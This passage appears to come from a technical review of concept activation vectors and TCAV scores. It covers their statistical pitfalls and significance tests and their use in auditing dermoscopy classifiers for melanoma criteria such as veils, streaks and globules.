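The weight vector $w$ and the pattern $h$ are related by $w = \sigma_t^2(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $I$ is the identity matrix. The weight vector is therefore the pattern corrected for how the activations vary together. This correction improves the separation but can turn the vector away from the direction of change.

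*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern under the name "Signal CAV" and finds that its scores vary less between runs than those of SVM weight vectors. *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the mean of all images from the mean of the concept images. The result points in the same direction as the pattern because the overall mean lies on the line between the two group means.

A layer with only two activations is enough to show how the vectors differ. Let $c$ be 1 if a lesion has a blue-whitish veil and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ be 1 if it has irregular globules. Globules are the distractor here, a feature that affects the activations but is not the one under test. Suppose that

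$$a_1 = c + d, \qquad a_2 = d$$

and that, to begin with, veils and globules occur independently. The weight vector is $(1,-1)$, because $a_1 - a_2 = c$ identifies the veil without error. The pattern is $(1,0)$, because images with a veil have a higher $a_1$ on average and the same $a_2$.

Suppose the melanoma logit has the gradient $(1,2)$. Adding a veil without changing the globules raises $a_1$ by 1 and leaves $a_2$ unchanged, so the true effect is +1. The pattern gives $1\times1 + 2\times0 = +1$. The weight vector gives $1\times1 + 2\times(-1) = -1$, which has the wrong sign. Its second entry serves only to cancel the globules, but the sensitivity calculation treats it as if a veil lowered $a_2$. This error can't be detected from the accuracy of the fit, which is 100%.

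In practice, veils and globules are correlated. Suppose 80% of the images with a veil have globules and 20% of the others do. The mean of $d$ then differs by 0.6 between the sets, and the pattern becomes $(1.6, 0.6)$, while the weight vector is still $(1,-1)$. If the gradient is $(-1,3)$, a veil lowers the logit by 1, but the pattern gives $-1.6 + 1.8 = +0.2$. This time the weight vector gives the right sign, but its value of −4 is four times too large.

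| Veils and globules | Gradient | Weight vector | Pattern | True effect of a veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (1, 2) | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Independent | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlated | (−1, 3) | −4 | +0.2 | −1 |

In the middle row the logit does not depend on the veil at all, yet the weight vector reports a negative response.

The pattern fails in the last row because it adds the distractor's effect to the concept's own. Globules raise both activations by 1, which raises the logit by 2, and 0.6 of that, or 1.2, outweighs the veil's −1. If the auditor matches the two sets so that globules are equally common in both, the pattern returns to $(1,0)$ and gives the correct −1. The auditor can only do this for features that have labels.

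### How the two directions compare in tests

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector on images where they could establish the true direction. They stamped a time onto 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, brightened some X-rays of children's hands and generated pictures of artificial birds. For each image, the true direction is the activations with the concept minus the activations without it. In VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, the pattern was closer to this direction than the SVM weight vector was, at every layer and in all three collections. The weight vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The comparison favors the pattern, because averaging these differences over matched pairs of images produces a pattern by definition. But an auditor does want the vector to represent the change caused by adding the artifact.

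Each of the ten bird classes had one defining part, such as a particular yellow beak, and all other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part. The TCAV score, which is the share of target images with positive sensitivity, should therefore have been far from the neutral value of 0.5. Patterns gave the maximum distance of 0.5 for both VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the weight vectors of four kinds of linear classifier gave smaller distances. Patterns work best when distractors occur independently of the concept, as the random parts did here.

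Pahde and colleagues also tried to remove the timestamp shortcut by retraining the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the fitted vector. If the vector represents the timestamp, the timestamp should then stop affecting the classifier's predictions. Before the correction, VGG-16 had an accuracy of 82% on clean images and 28% when every image had a timestamp. Penalising sensitivity along the weight vectors raised accuracy on stamped images to at most 37%, while using the pattern instead raised it to 69%, with 80% on clean images. For ResNet-18, the pattern raised accuracy on stamped images from 54% to 73%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%, so the penalty probably also removed something useful.

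The advantage was smaller for real artifacts. When the researchers pasted rulers onto the test images, VGG-16's accuracy was 72% before correction, 74% to 77% after correction with weight vectors, and 79% after correction with the pattern. For skin markings, accuracy stayed at 75% with every method.

Rane and colleagues tested correlated artifacts on a classifier that had learned to rely on the lens circle. They added a timestamp, which the classifier had never seen, to some of the images with a circle. The timestamp's importance should have been zero. As the correlation between the two artifacts grew, the pattern gave a steady but wrong estimate near 9%, while the weight vector's estimate varied between 0.5% and 11%. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses how to separate the concepts' directions after fitting.

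An auditor can compute both vectors from the same activations with little extra computation. If their sensitivities have opposite signs, distractors are distorting at least one of the vectors. Matching signs are weaker evidence that the vectors are reliable, because both signs can be wrong.

### The last-layer trap

Many networks, including ResNet and EfficientNet, average the output of their last convolutional block over all positions and then apply one linear step. Write $a_{pk}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, $P$ for the number of positions and $u_k$ for the output weights. The melanoma logit is

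$$z = b + \sum_k u_k\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_{pk}$$

and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_{pk}} = \frac{u_k}{P}$$

The gradient does not depend on the activations, so it is the same for every image. If the auditor works with averaged activations, every image has the sensitivity $u^{\top}v$. Either all target images have a positive sensitivity or none do, so the TCAV score is exactly 1 or 0. Aslam and colleagues prove this as a theorem. The choice of target images therefore makes no difference, and melanomas and nevi always get the same score for the melanoma logit.

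The problem is easy to miss because auditors usually repeat the fit with different images and report the mean score. If 17 of 20 CAVs have a positive $u^{\top}v$, meaning that they lie within 90 degrees of the output weights, the mean is 0.85. A reader will mistake this for the share of melanomas that respond to the concept. A CAV at 89 degrees to the weights also adds as much to the mean as one parallel to them.

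When Rahman and colleagues ran Captum on the last layers of their skin lesion classifiers, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. Scores like these may explain why every method achieved a perfect distance of 0.5 for ResNet-18 in the bird experiment. Both 0 and 1 are 0.5 away from the neutral score of 0.5, so any vector, even one pointing the wrong way, would have achieved that distance on the output of the final block.

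Nicolson and colleagues do not recommend scoring the last layer, but Aslam and colleagues propose it as a quick substitute for scoring the last five, since its score needs only one multiplication of two vectors. Aslam and colleagues measure the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their TCAV scores. Across five datasets, including one used to test melanoma classifiers with Derm7pt criteria, the four layers before the last mostly had an agreement above 0.75 with it.

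An agreement of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because it allows an average difference of 0.25, and a layer that scored 0.5 for every concept would still have an agreement of 0.5 with a layer that scored only 0 or 1. The last layer may give a fair idea of the sign of the response, but it cannot give the share of melanomas that respond. To measure that share, the auditor needs a layer with at least one non-linear step after it. At the last layer, the angle between the CAV and the output weights is more informative than the TCAV score.

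### Why layers can disagree

Even away from the last layer, CAVs for the same concept can give opposite results in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues call vectors in two layers consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations always has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's activations. Non-linear operations between the layers normally prevent this. For example, if the network sets negative values to zero between the two layers, raising an activation from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but raising it from −3 to −2 changes nothing. No single vector in the later layer can reproduce both results. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency requires the part of the network between the layers to be linear, apart from a component that repeats at intervals of exactly the first vector, which is unlikely in practice.

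CAVs from different layers may also represent different aspects of the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that strongly matched the CAVs for "car" in a network trained on everyday photographs. The images showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars for later ones. In a skin lesion classifier, a CAV for irregular streaks from an early layer might represent any thin dark line, including a hair, while one from a later layer might represent lines at the edge of a lesion.

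To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues checked whether each layer's score was above or below the average for random CAVs. Their consistency measure is 1 if all layers are on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. In the everyday-photograph network, it averaged 0.868 over 96 combinations of concept and class. Thirteen of the 96 scored 0.5 or lower, where 0.5 corresponds to a six-to-two split among eight layers. Large disagreements between layers were uncommon, but an auditor who tests only one layer would not notice them.

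In one melanoma classifier, the TCAV score for rulers was above the random average in layer 3.4 and below it in layer 4.2. The accuracies of the CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so they gave little reason to prefer either layer's score. The two scores probably measured different things. Layer 4.2 is the final block of a ResNet-50, and only average pooling and a linear layer normally follow it, so the gradient of the melanoma logit there is the same for every image. Each CAV then scores either 0 or 1, and the average is the fraction of CAVs with a positive derivative, not the fraction of images.

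A CAV's scores can agree across layers even when the CAV represents its criterion poorly. In one skin lesion classifier, scores for many of the clinical features were consistent across layers, although the CAVs had accuracies of only 50% to 75%. If a criterion is confounded with the diagnosis in the example images, the CAVs in every layer may point partly towards melanoma, which would make their scores agree.

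No layer is best for every concept. Pahde and colleagues note that networks learn abstract concepts, such as band-aids, closer to the output. Nicolson and colleagues found that accuracy for dark corners and dark borders fell in later layers. They recommend testing several layers. It makes sense for the auditor to choose these layers before seeing any scores and to report them all.

### Position in the image

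A CAV fitted to flattened activations has a separate entry for every channel at every position, so it can represent a concept in one place. If all the rulers in the concept set lie along the bottom edge, the vector may have large entries there and entries near zero elsewhere. The sensitivity then measures how the classifier's output changes when ruler-like activations grow stronger at the bottom of the image. The test could miss a classifier's response to rulers along the top edge.

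Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", and confirmed that position can matter. For that class, CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while CAVs for stripes on the right often had scores that did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

They also offer a simple check. For each position $p$, the auditor computes the length of the CAV's entries across all channels,

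$$S_p = \sqrt{\sum_k v_{pk}^2}$$

and displays the results as a map. In the melanoma classifier, the maps for clinical features were strongest in the centre, where the lesion normally lies. In earlier layers, the map for dark corners was strongest in the corners, as it should be, but the map for dark borders was strong mainly along the top, which suggested that the vector did not represent borders on the other sides well.

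Nicolson and colleagues then flipped the example images at random, horizontally and vertically, so that an artifact was equally likely to appear on either side. The CAVs became more accurate, and more layers gave significant results, but the map for dark borders changed only slightly. Flipping is an easy precaution when fitting a CAV for rulers, but the auditor still needs to check the map afterwards.

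Averaging the activations removes the dependence on position, but a step along the vector then adds ruler-like activations everywhere, including on the lesion, where rulers rarely lie and where their parallel marks might have the same effect as streaks. The sensitivity combines the response at the edge of the image with the response on the lesion, so if the two have opposite signs, it takes the sign of the larger one.

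## Computing the TCAV score and testing it against chance

Once the CAV $v$ is fitted, the auditor computes the concept sensitivity of each target image. If $h(a)$ is the melanoma logit that the rest of the network computes from a layer's activations $a$, the sensitivity is

$$S(a) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \epsilon v) - h(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient $\nabla h(a)$ by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the results. The TCAV score is the share of the $m$ target images with a positive sensitivity:

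$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\#\{i : S(a_i) > 0\}}{m}$$

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the melanoma logit is $h = 2a_1 - a_1^2 + a_2$. The gradient is then $(2 - 2a_1,\ 1)$. With a CAV of $(0.8, 0.6)$, the sensitivity is

$$S = 0.8\,(2 - 2a_1) + 0.6 = 2.2 - 1.6a_1$$

| Melanoma | $a_1$ | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | (1.6, 1) | 1.88 |
| B | 0.6 | (0.8, 1) | 1.24 |
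| C | 1.0 | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| D | 1.5 | (−1, 1) | −0.20 |
| E | 2.0 | (−2, 1) | −1.00 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

The size of the sensitivities does not affect the score. If A, B and C had sensitivities of 0.01 and D and E had −5, the score would still be 0.6, although the average sensitivity would be strongly negative. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that accounts for size, but the share of positive sensitivities became the standard.

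A small change in the CAV can change the score substantially. Turning the CAV by just over 8 degrees, to about (0.70, 0.71), increases the sensitivity of D from −0.20 to just above zero, which raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8.

A score of 1 means a small step along the CAV raises the melanoma logit for every target image. It does not mean that the effect is large, that the melanomas show the criterion, or that the classifier needs the criterion to recognise them. A score of 0 usually means the step lowers the logit for every image. But Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a classifier whose sensitivity is exactly zero also scores 0, because zero is not positive. A score of 0.5 can come from a classifier that barely responds to the criterion, or from one that responds strongly but in opposite directions on two halves of the melanomas.

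A negative sensitivity also does not show that the feature lowered the melanoma score. In the example, $a_1$ contributes $2a_1 - a_1^2$ to the logit. This contribution is 0.75 for melanoma D and would be 0 if $a_1$ were 0, so the activation raised D's melanoma score. The sensitivity is negative because the contribution peaks at $a_1 = 1$ and D's activation is above that. Similarly, a melanoma with an extensive blue-whitish veil could have a negative sensitivity to the veil even though the veil raised its score.

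### Repeated fits and random CAVs

Even two random batches of images yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random contrast set each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. The t-statistic is this difference divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs.

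Many later auditors compare the scores with those of random CAVs instead of 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues fitted 30 CAVs per concept, and made random CAVs by fitting one random set of images against another. They used Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different spreads, and required a p-value below 0.01. The random CAVs often had a mean score very close to 0.5. This is expected, because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2.

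Researchers disagree about how to divide the available images among the runs. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random contrast images, and found the same in experiments on images, tables and text. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling as $N$ grew. They attribute this to target images like melanoma D, whose sensitivity is at or near zero and can change sign even when the vector barely moves. They recommend averaging over several runs of modest size, because the variance of the average falls as $1/s$ for $s$ independent runs.

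Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller runs produce noisier vectors, which pull the average score towards 0.5. In their model, an image's sensitivity is normally distributed across fits. Suppose an image's true sensitivity is positive, and a CAV fitted to all the available examples would get the sign right 97.7% of the time. If the auditor splits the same examples among 20 runs, the image's expected contribution to the score drops from 0.977 to 0.67.

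They propose fitting a single CAV to all the examples and replacing the yes-or-no count with a graded one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(a_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of the image's sensitivity over possible fits, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If $\tau_i$ is 0.4 for all five melanomas in the example, the graded score is 0.65. Raising D's sensitivity from −0.20 to just above zero increases the score only to 0.69.

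In tests on bird photographs, the ordinary TCAV score varied the most between fits, while the ranking of the concepts hardly depended on the method. Using a graded count did not correct a CAV that represented the wrong thing. The CAVs for some attributes partly reflected which species had the attribute, much as a CAV for streaks can partly reflect the diagnosis, and adding images did not remove that error.

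### Why the t-test finds too much

Concept images are scarce for dermoscopic criteria. Derm7pt has 195 images with a veil, so 20 separate sets would have fewer than ten images each. Auditors reuse images instead, so the runs are not independent. When Rahman and colleagues used expert labels, they drew sets of 60 from as few as 142 images, so two sets could share about 25. Lucieri and colleagues also refitted each criterion on random splits of one annotated collection. If the concept set stays the same in every run, the spread of the scores does not measure how they would change with other examples of the criterion.

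In a simple model of this problem, the "concept set" is really a random batch of images, the contrast sets are random batches of the same size, and the CAV is the difference between the two group means. Any chance peculiarity of the concept set recurs in every run, so the runs agree with one another even though there is no real concept. With $n$ runs, this agreement inflates the t-test statistic by a factor of $\sqrt{n+1}$. At the 5% level, the test would find a significant sensitivity for a given image about 65% of the time with 20 runs and 93% of the time with 500.

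Even when runs are independent, enough of them will make a trivial difference significant. If the mean score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the difference from 0.5 is 0.9 standard errors after 20 runs and 4.5 after 500, although the classifier's response is the same.

The distribution of the random scores matters too. At a layer where the gradient differs little between images, a random CAV tends to raise the logit for nearly all of them or almost none, so its score is close to 0 or 1. At the last layer, where the gradient is constant, every score is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose half of the random CAVs score 0.05 and the other half 0.95. A criterion that scores 0.95 in every run differs significantly from the random mean of 0.5, even though every random CAV is just as far from that mean.

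The random mean can also differ from 0.5. Rahman and colleagues fitted their random CAVs by comparing one fixed random set of images with each of 20 others. These vectors all point towards the fixed set, so a peculiarity of that set can shift all their scores in the same direction.

### The permutation test

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, proposed a different test. Several of them worked in the dermatology department of the University of California, San Francisco, though they did not test the method on skin lesions. The auditor takes the images used to fit the CAV, shuffles the concept labels among them, fits a new vector and computes its score. After $R$ shuffles, for instance 500, the p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose score is at least as far from 0.5 as the real one:

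$$p = \frac{\#\{r : |T_r - 0.5| \ge |T - 0.5|\}}{R}$$

Here $T$ is the score of the real CAV and $T_r$ is the score of shuffled CAV number $r$. The test does not assume that scores are normally distributed. In the example where the random CAVs score 0.05 or 0.95, a criterion that scores 0.95 gets a p-value of 1.

Pfau and colleagues measured false positives using GoogLeNet, a network trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet. They tested textures with great white sharks and colours with aprons, expecting both pairs to be unrelated. The usual TCAV procedure with its t-test gave a significant result in 100% of the tests for both pairs, with or without a correction for multiple testing. Their own method had a false positive rate of 13% for textures and 5% for colours before the correction, and 0% for both after it.

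Their method also scores the images differently, by taking a finite step along the CAV, so they tested the two changes separately on textures and sharks. These are the false positive rates before correction:

| Significance test | Finite-step score | Ordinary TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with uniformly random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

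The permutation test did not solve the problem on its own. With the ordinary TCAV score, 60% of the results were still significant, compared with the 5% or so expected if the network ignored texture. Some of the "false" positives may be real, since nobody knows how GoogLeNet recognises a shark and it may use texture to some extent. The samples were also small. The percentages fit 15 tests (three textures at five layers), in which case 13% is two results. The correction that brought the rate to 0% also makes real effects harder to detect. Pfau and colleagues repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments to check for missed effects, but the correct answers there are unknown as well.

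For a dermoscopic criterion, free shuffling has the same drawback as random directions. The two shuffled sets contain similar shares of melanomas, so a CAV that represents the diagnosis can easily outscore the shuffled CAVs. The auditor can prevent this by shuffling labels only among images with the same diagnosis. Each shuffled concept set then contains as many melanomas as the real one, and the real CAV's score has to differ from those of vectors that also point towards melanoma. Since these vectors may all score well above 0.5, the auditor should measure the real score's distance from their average rather than from 0.5.

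### A finite step instead of a gradient

A gradient describes the response to an extremely small step. Pfau and colleagues instead move the activations a fixed distance $\alpha$ along the CAV, usually 10, and run the rest of the network again:

$$\Delta(a) = f(a + \alpha v) - f(a)$$

Here $f$ is the predicted probability of the class. The result includes any curvature in the network's response between the two points.

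In the worked example, with the logit in place of the probability, a step of length $\alpha$ changes the output by $\alpha S - 0.64\alpha^2$. For a step of 1, the change for melanoma C is 0.60 − 0.64 = −0.04, although the gradient alone would give a rise of 0.60. Only A and B still have a positive response, so the score falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With a step of 0.1, it stays at 0.6. The score therefore depends on the step length, and a long step may produce activations that no real image would.

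Pfau and colleagues tested the measure on images of lymph node tissue. They raised the contrast of the cancerous images before training, so that the network could use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each validation image by 3% and recorded the change in the prediction as the true effect. For each pair of images, they checked whether a method correctly identified the one with the larger effect, which guessing would do half the time.

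| Layer, from early to late | Finite step | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

The paper's main comparison, 92% against 45%, uses the layer where the gradient did worst. On pictures of clothing with artificial textures, the finite step ordered 64% of the pairs correctly and the gradient 53%.

They conclude that the gradient fails because the network's response is curved, but their figures cast doubt on this. At the early layer, a step of 0.1 ordered 81% of the pairs correctly, and the average change in probability grew in proportion to the step between 0.1 and 10, as it would if the response were nearly linear. The cause may instead be the gradient measure in their comparison, which they describe as a cosine similarity. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the gradient and so discards how strongly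 the network's output responds for each image. This would distort a ranking of images but would not affect the TCAV score, which uses only the sign of each directional derivative.

No one appears to have directly replicated either the false positive rates or the benchmark, and later studies give mixed support. Rahman and colleagues found that a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses showed TCAV effects 83% as large as those of typical melanoma classifiers, which supports the criticism. But Nicolson and colleagues used a t-test on a melanoma classifier and found that many of the results for artifacts were not significant, so the test does not always produce a positive result. Both groups still used Welch's t-test. An auditor has good reason to prefer a permutation test, but the rates of 100% and 0% come from two ImageNet pairings and are not estimates of the rates for skin lesions.

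### Testing many criteria, layers and diagnoses

An audit of seven criteria at four layers, with melanomas and nevi as separate target groups, involves 56 tests. If the classifier responded to none of the criteria, valid tests at the 5% level would still give about three significant results on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 94%.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 56 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/56, or about 0.0009. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/m$, and treats the first $k$ results as significant. Suppose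 seven criteria have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.015, 0.025, 0.20, 0.41 and 0.70. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so only the smallest p-value is significant, while the four smallest are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

A correction for multiple testing should count every test the auditor ran, even if the report includes only the layer with the most striking result. Kim and colleagues divided the significance level by 2, which would be far too lenient for an audit with 56 tests. Rahman and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg across their seven criteria, but this does not account for the choice of layer or target group.

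A strict threshold also requires many shuffles. The real labelling is one of the possible labellings, so a safer p-value counts it by adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. With $R$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is then $1/(R+1)$. For 18 shuffles this is 0.053, so no result can reach the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 56 tests at that level requires at least 1,119 shuffled CAVs for each criterion and layer. Pfau and colleagues save time by stopping as soon as a significant result is no longer possible.

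Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix a test that produces wrong p-values. In the shark and apron tests, every t-test result remained significant after Bonferroni correction.

### What to report beside the score

The mean sensitivity measures the size of the concept's effect, which the TCAV score leaves out. It is 0.50 in the worked example, but this number is hard to interpret on its own because activations are larger in some layers than in others. When comparing layers, Nicolson and colleagues used steps of 1% of the average length of a layer's activation vectors, and the same step works here. If that average length is 20, the step is 0.2, and a mean sensitivity of 0.50 corresponds to a change of about 0.1 in the logit. To compare classifiers, the auditor can divide this change by the standard deviation of each classifier's logits on real images, as Rahman and colleagues did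 for the effects of their artificial images.

Studies should report the spread over runs as a standard deviation or, better, plot all the scores. A standard error shrinks as runs are added, so it makes an unstable result look precise. Some of the runs should use different concept images, because changing only the contrast set leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of concept images.

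Readers also need to see the full distribution of the random scores, because the mean can be 0.5 whether the scores cluster near 0.5 or split between values near 0 and 1. A criterion with a score of 0.85 stands out if 95% of the random CAVs score between 0.4 and 0.6, but not if that 95% ranges from 0.05 to 0.95.

Reports should give the CAV's accuracy on held-out images alongside every TCAV score, because the score does not show how accurate the CAV is. When Nicolson and colleagues changed the contrast images for their clinical features, the CAVs became more accurate, but the TCAV scores looked much the same.

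## Results with dermoscopic criteria

In 2020, Lucieri and colleagues ran the first concept test of a skin lesion classifier. They used a network from the RECOD Lab at the University of Campinas in Brazil, whose entry to the ISIC 2017 contest had combined seven networks and achieved the best AUC for melanoma, 0.874. The network they chose has the Inception v4 design and was trained on 9,640 images to distinguish nevus, melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth of the skin's outer layer.

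They fitted the CAVs at the layer mixed_6h. Several convolutional blocks with non-linear steps lie between this layer and the output, so a TCAV score there can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For each criterion, they fitted 20 CAVs, each on a different random split of the annotated images. They then compared the 20 scores with those of 50 random CAVs, using a t-test at the 5% level.

### Which criteria pushed towards nevus and which towards melanoma

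With CAVs from Derm7pt, a typical pigment network, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules raised the nevus logit. An atypical pigment network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures, and a blue-whitish veil lowered it. All of these effects were reversed for the melanoma logit. Lucieri and colleagues concluded that the classifier uses the criteria as the medical literature describes them.

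One result for "any pigment network" was not significant. The CAV for this concept combined typical and atypical networks, whose opposite effects may have cancelled out. The results for streaks of any kind were closer to those for irregular streaks, which make up 71% of the streak images.

The reversal between nevus and melanoma is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary training tends to produce it. The usual loss for several diagnoses, cross-entropy, has the following gradient with respect to the logit $z_k$ of diagnosis $k$:

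$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others. Both the probabilities and the $y_k$ add up to 1, so the gradients add up to 0. Each training step therefore changes the output weights of the three diagnoses by amounts that roughly cancel. If the weights were small to begin with, the sum of the three logits stays nearly constant, and for any one image

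$$S_{\text{nevus}} + S_{\text{melanoma}} + S_{\text{keratosis}} \approx 0$$

where $S$ is the concept sensitivity of each logit. A criterion that lowers the nevus logit must then raise at least one of the others. In a network with only two diagnoses, it must raise the melanoma logit. The two sets of scores come from different target images, so they need not be exact mirror images, but a reader should not count them as two separate confirmations.

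The PH2 results pointed the same way but had less support, because Lucieri and colleagues dropped every criterion with a validation accuracy below 55%. Even this threshold is lenient, since a CAV can pass it while misclassifying 45% of the validation images. Among the remaining criteria, a typical network, regular dots and globules, and a symmetrical shape favoured nevus, while asymmetry along two axes and three or more colours favoured melanoma.

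As a further check, they ranked 300 test images by their position along a CAV and displayed the five at each end. They thought these images looked right for typical pigment network, irregular streaks and regression. They did not report how many of the other 290 images showed each criterion.

### Why seborrheic keratosis looked like melanoma

The criteria had much the same effect on the seborrheic keratosis logit as on the melanoma logit. The exception in the Derm7pt results was "any pigment network", which lowered the keratosis logit. A veil, regression structures and irregular streaks raised the scores for both melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, which is benign.

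This is less surprising given that the checklist was meant to separate melanomas from nevi, according to *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* places the checklist in the second step of a two-step procedure. In the first step, the doctor decides whether the lesion comes from pigment-producing cells. A seborrheic keratosis does not, so a doctor who recognises one does not go on to count its streaks, whereas the classifier has to make both decisions at once.

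Lucieri and colleagues offer a medical explanation. An earlier dermoscopy study found network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas in seborrheic keratoses, and the classifier may represent these in the same way as the corresponding signs of melanoma.

Another possible explanation is the choice of concept images. The Derm7pt images used show only melanomas and nevi, and most of those with irregular streaks are melanomas, so the CAV may point partly away from nevus. Since the three sensitivities add up to about zero, a direction away from nevus would tend to raise the other two logits, regardless of what the network had learned about streaks.

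A high TCAV score for melanoma does not show that a criterion is specific to melanoma. Suppose a small step along the CAV for irregular streaks changes a lesion's nevus logit by −3, its melanoma logit by +1 and its keratosis logit by +2. The lesion counts as positive in the TCAV score for melanoma because its melanoma logit rises. But the step makes melanoma less likely relative to keratosis, because the keratosis logit rises more.

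To test whether a criterion favours melanoma over keratosis, an auditor can reuse the existing CAV and calculate the gradient of the melanoma logit minus the keratosis logit. A positive sensitivity for this difference would mean that the criterion favours melanoma. Lucieri and colleagues reported only the separate scores, which support the weaker conclusion that the criteria push the network away from nevus.

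### From CAVs to explanations of single images

A TCAV score describes a group of images, but a doctor wants to know about an individual lesion. In *ExAID*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to produce short written explanations. They trained a new network, a SEResNeXt, to separate melanomas from nevi, and fitted new CAVs to images from Derm7pt and PH2. For each criterion, they averaged the directions from 200 fits.

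The program first calculates how far an image lies on the concept side of the boundary and uses two thresholds to label the criterion "absent", "moderate evidence" or "strong evidence". It then calculates the concept sensitivity for the predicted diagnosis. The sentence it produces lists the criterion as support if the sensitivity is positive and puts it after the word "despite" if the sensitivity is negative. For example, the sentence for one lesion gave the diagnosis as nevus despite streaks, irregular dots and globules and a veil. The diagnosis was wrong, and Lucieri and colleagues argue that such a sentence would prompt a doctor to look again.

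The diagnoses were correct for 83.6% of 165 Derm7pt test images and 88.9% of 1,295 ISIC 2019 images. Results for the criteria are given as macro F1 scores. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases that are detected, and macro F1 averages this score over images with and without the criterion. Guessing gives about 50% or less.

| Criterion | Derm7pt and PH2 test images | ISIC 2016 | ISIC 2017 |
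|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 79% | no labels | 50% |
| Blue-whitish veil | 72% | no labels | no labels |
| Streaks | 71% | 57% | 52% |
| Dots and globules | 63% | 53% | no labels |
| Regression structures | 59% | no labels | no labels |

Detection was close to chance on the two external datasets. Lucieri and colleagues attribute this to different annotation standards and to image artifacts, which they had removed from their own training set.

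These figures measure only whether a criterion is present. The evaluation does not check the other half of the sentence, which states whether the criterion counted for or against the diagnosis. The program decides this from the sign of the sensitivity and ignores its size. With two diagnoses, a criterion that supports melanoma will normally count against nevus. If the sign also hardly varies between images, the program will write "despite streaks" for nearly every nevus in which it detects streaks, and the doctor will learn little from the phrase about how the network handled that particular lesion.

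### Do the results survive a change of hospital?

Classifiers often lose accuracy on images from another hospital, where cameras, lighting and patients differ. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores* (2025), Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues studied whether the results of concept tests also change. They trained 48 networks, 16 on each of three image collections, using variants of VGG16, VGG19, Inception v3 and ResNet-50.

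| Training collection | Nevi | Melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| BCN20000 | 2,721 | 1,918 |
| HAM10000 | 4,234 | 465 |
| MSK | 1,282 | 565 |

The researchers fitted 20 CAVs per network for each of eight criteria from Derm7pt. The mean F1 score on held-out Derm7pt images was 0.705, compared with 0.510 for random labels. They then computed TCAV scores for each network on target images from all three collections, and 78.1% of the scores differed significantly from a baseline of 0.5. They had confirmed this baseline with 160 random CAVs on one network and applied it to all 48.

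To compare so many scores, they introduced the concept detection score (CDS). TCAV scores are awkward to average because agreement with the checklist means a score near 1 for a veil and melanoma but near 0 for a veil and nevus. The CDS turns the second kind around:

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{w\,|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i=1}^{w} T'_{c,i}, \qquad T' = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } c \text{ indicates the target diagnosis}\\ 1-T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

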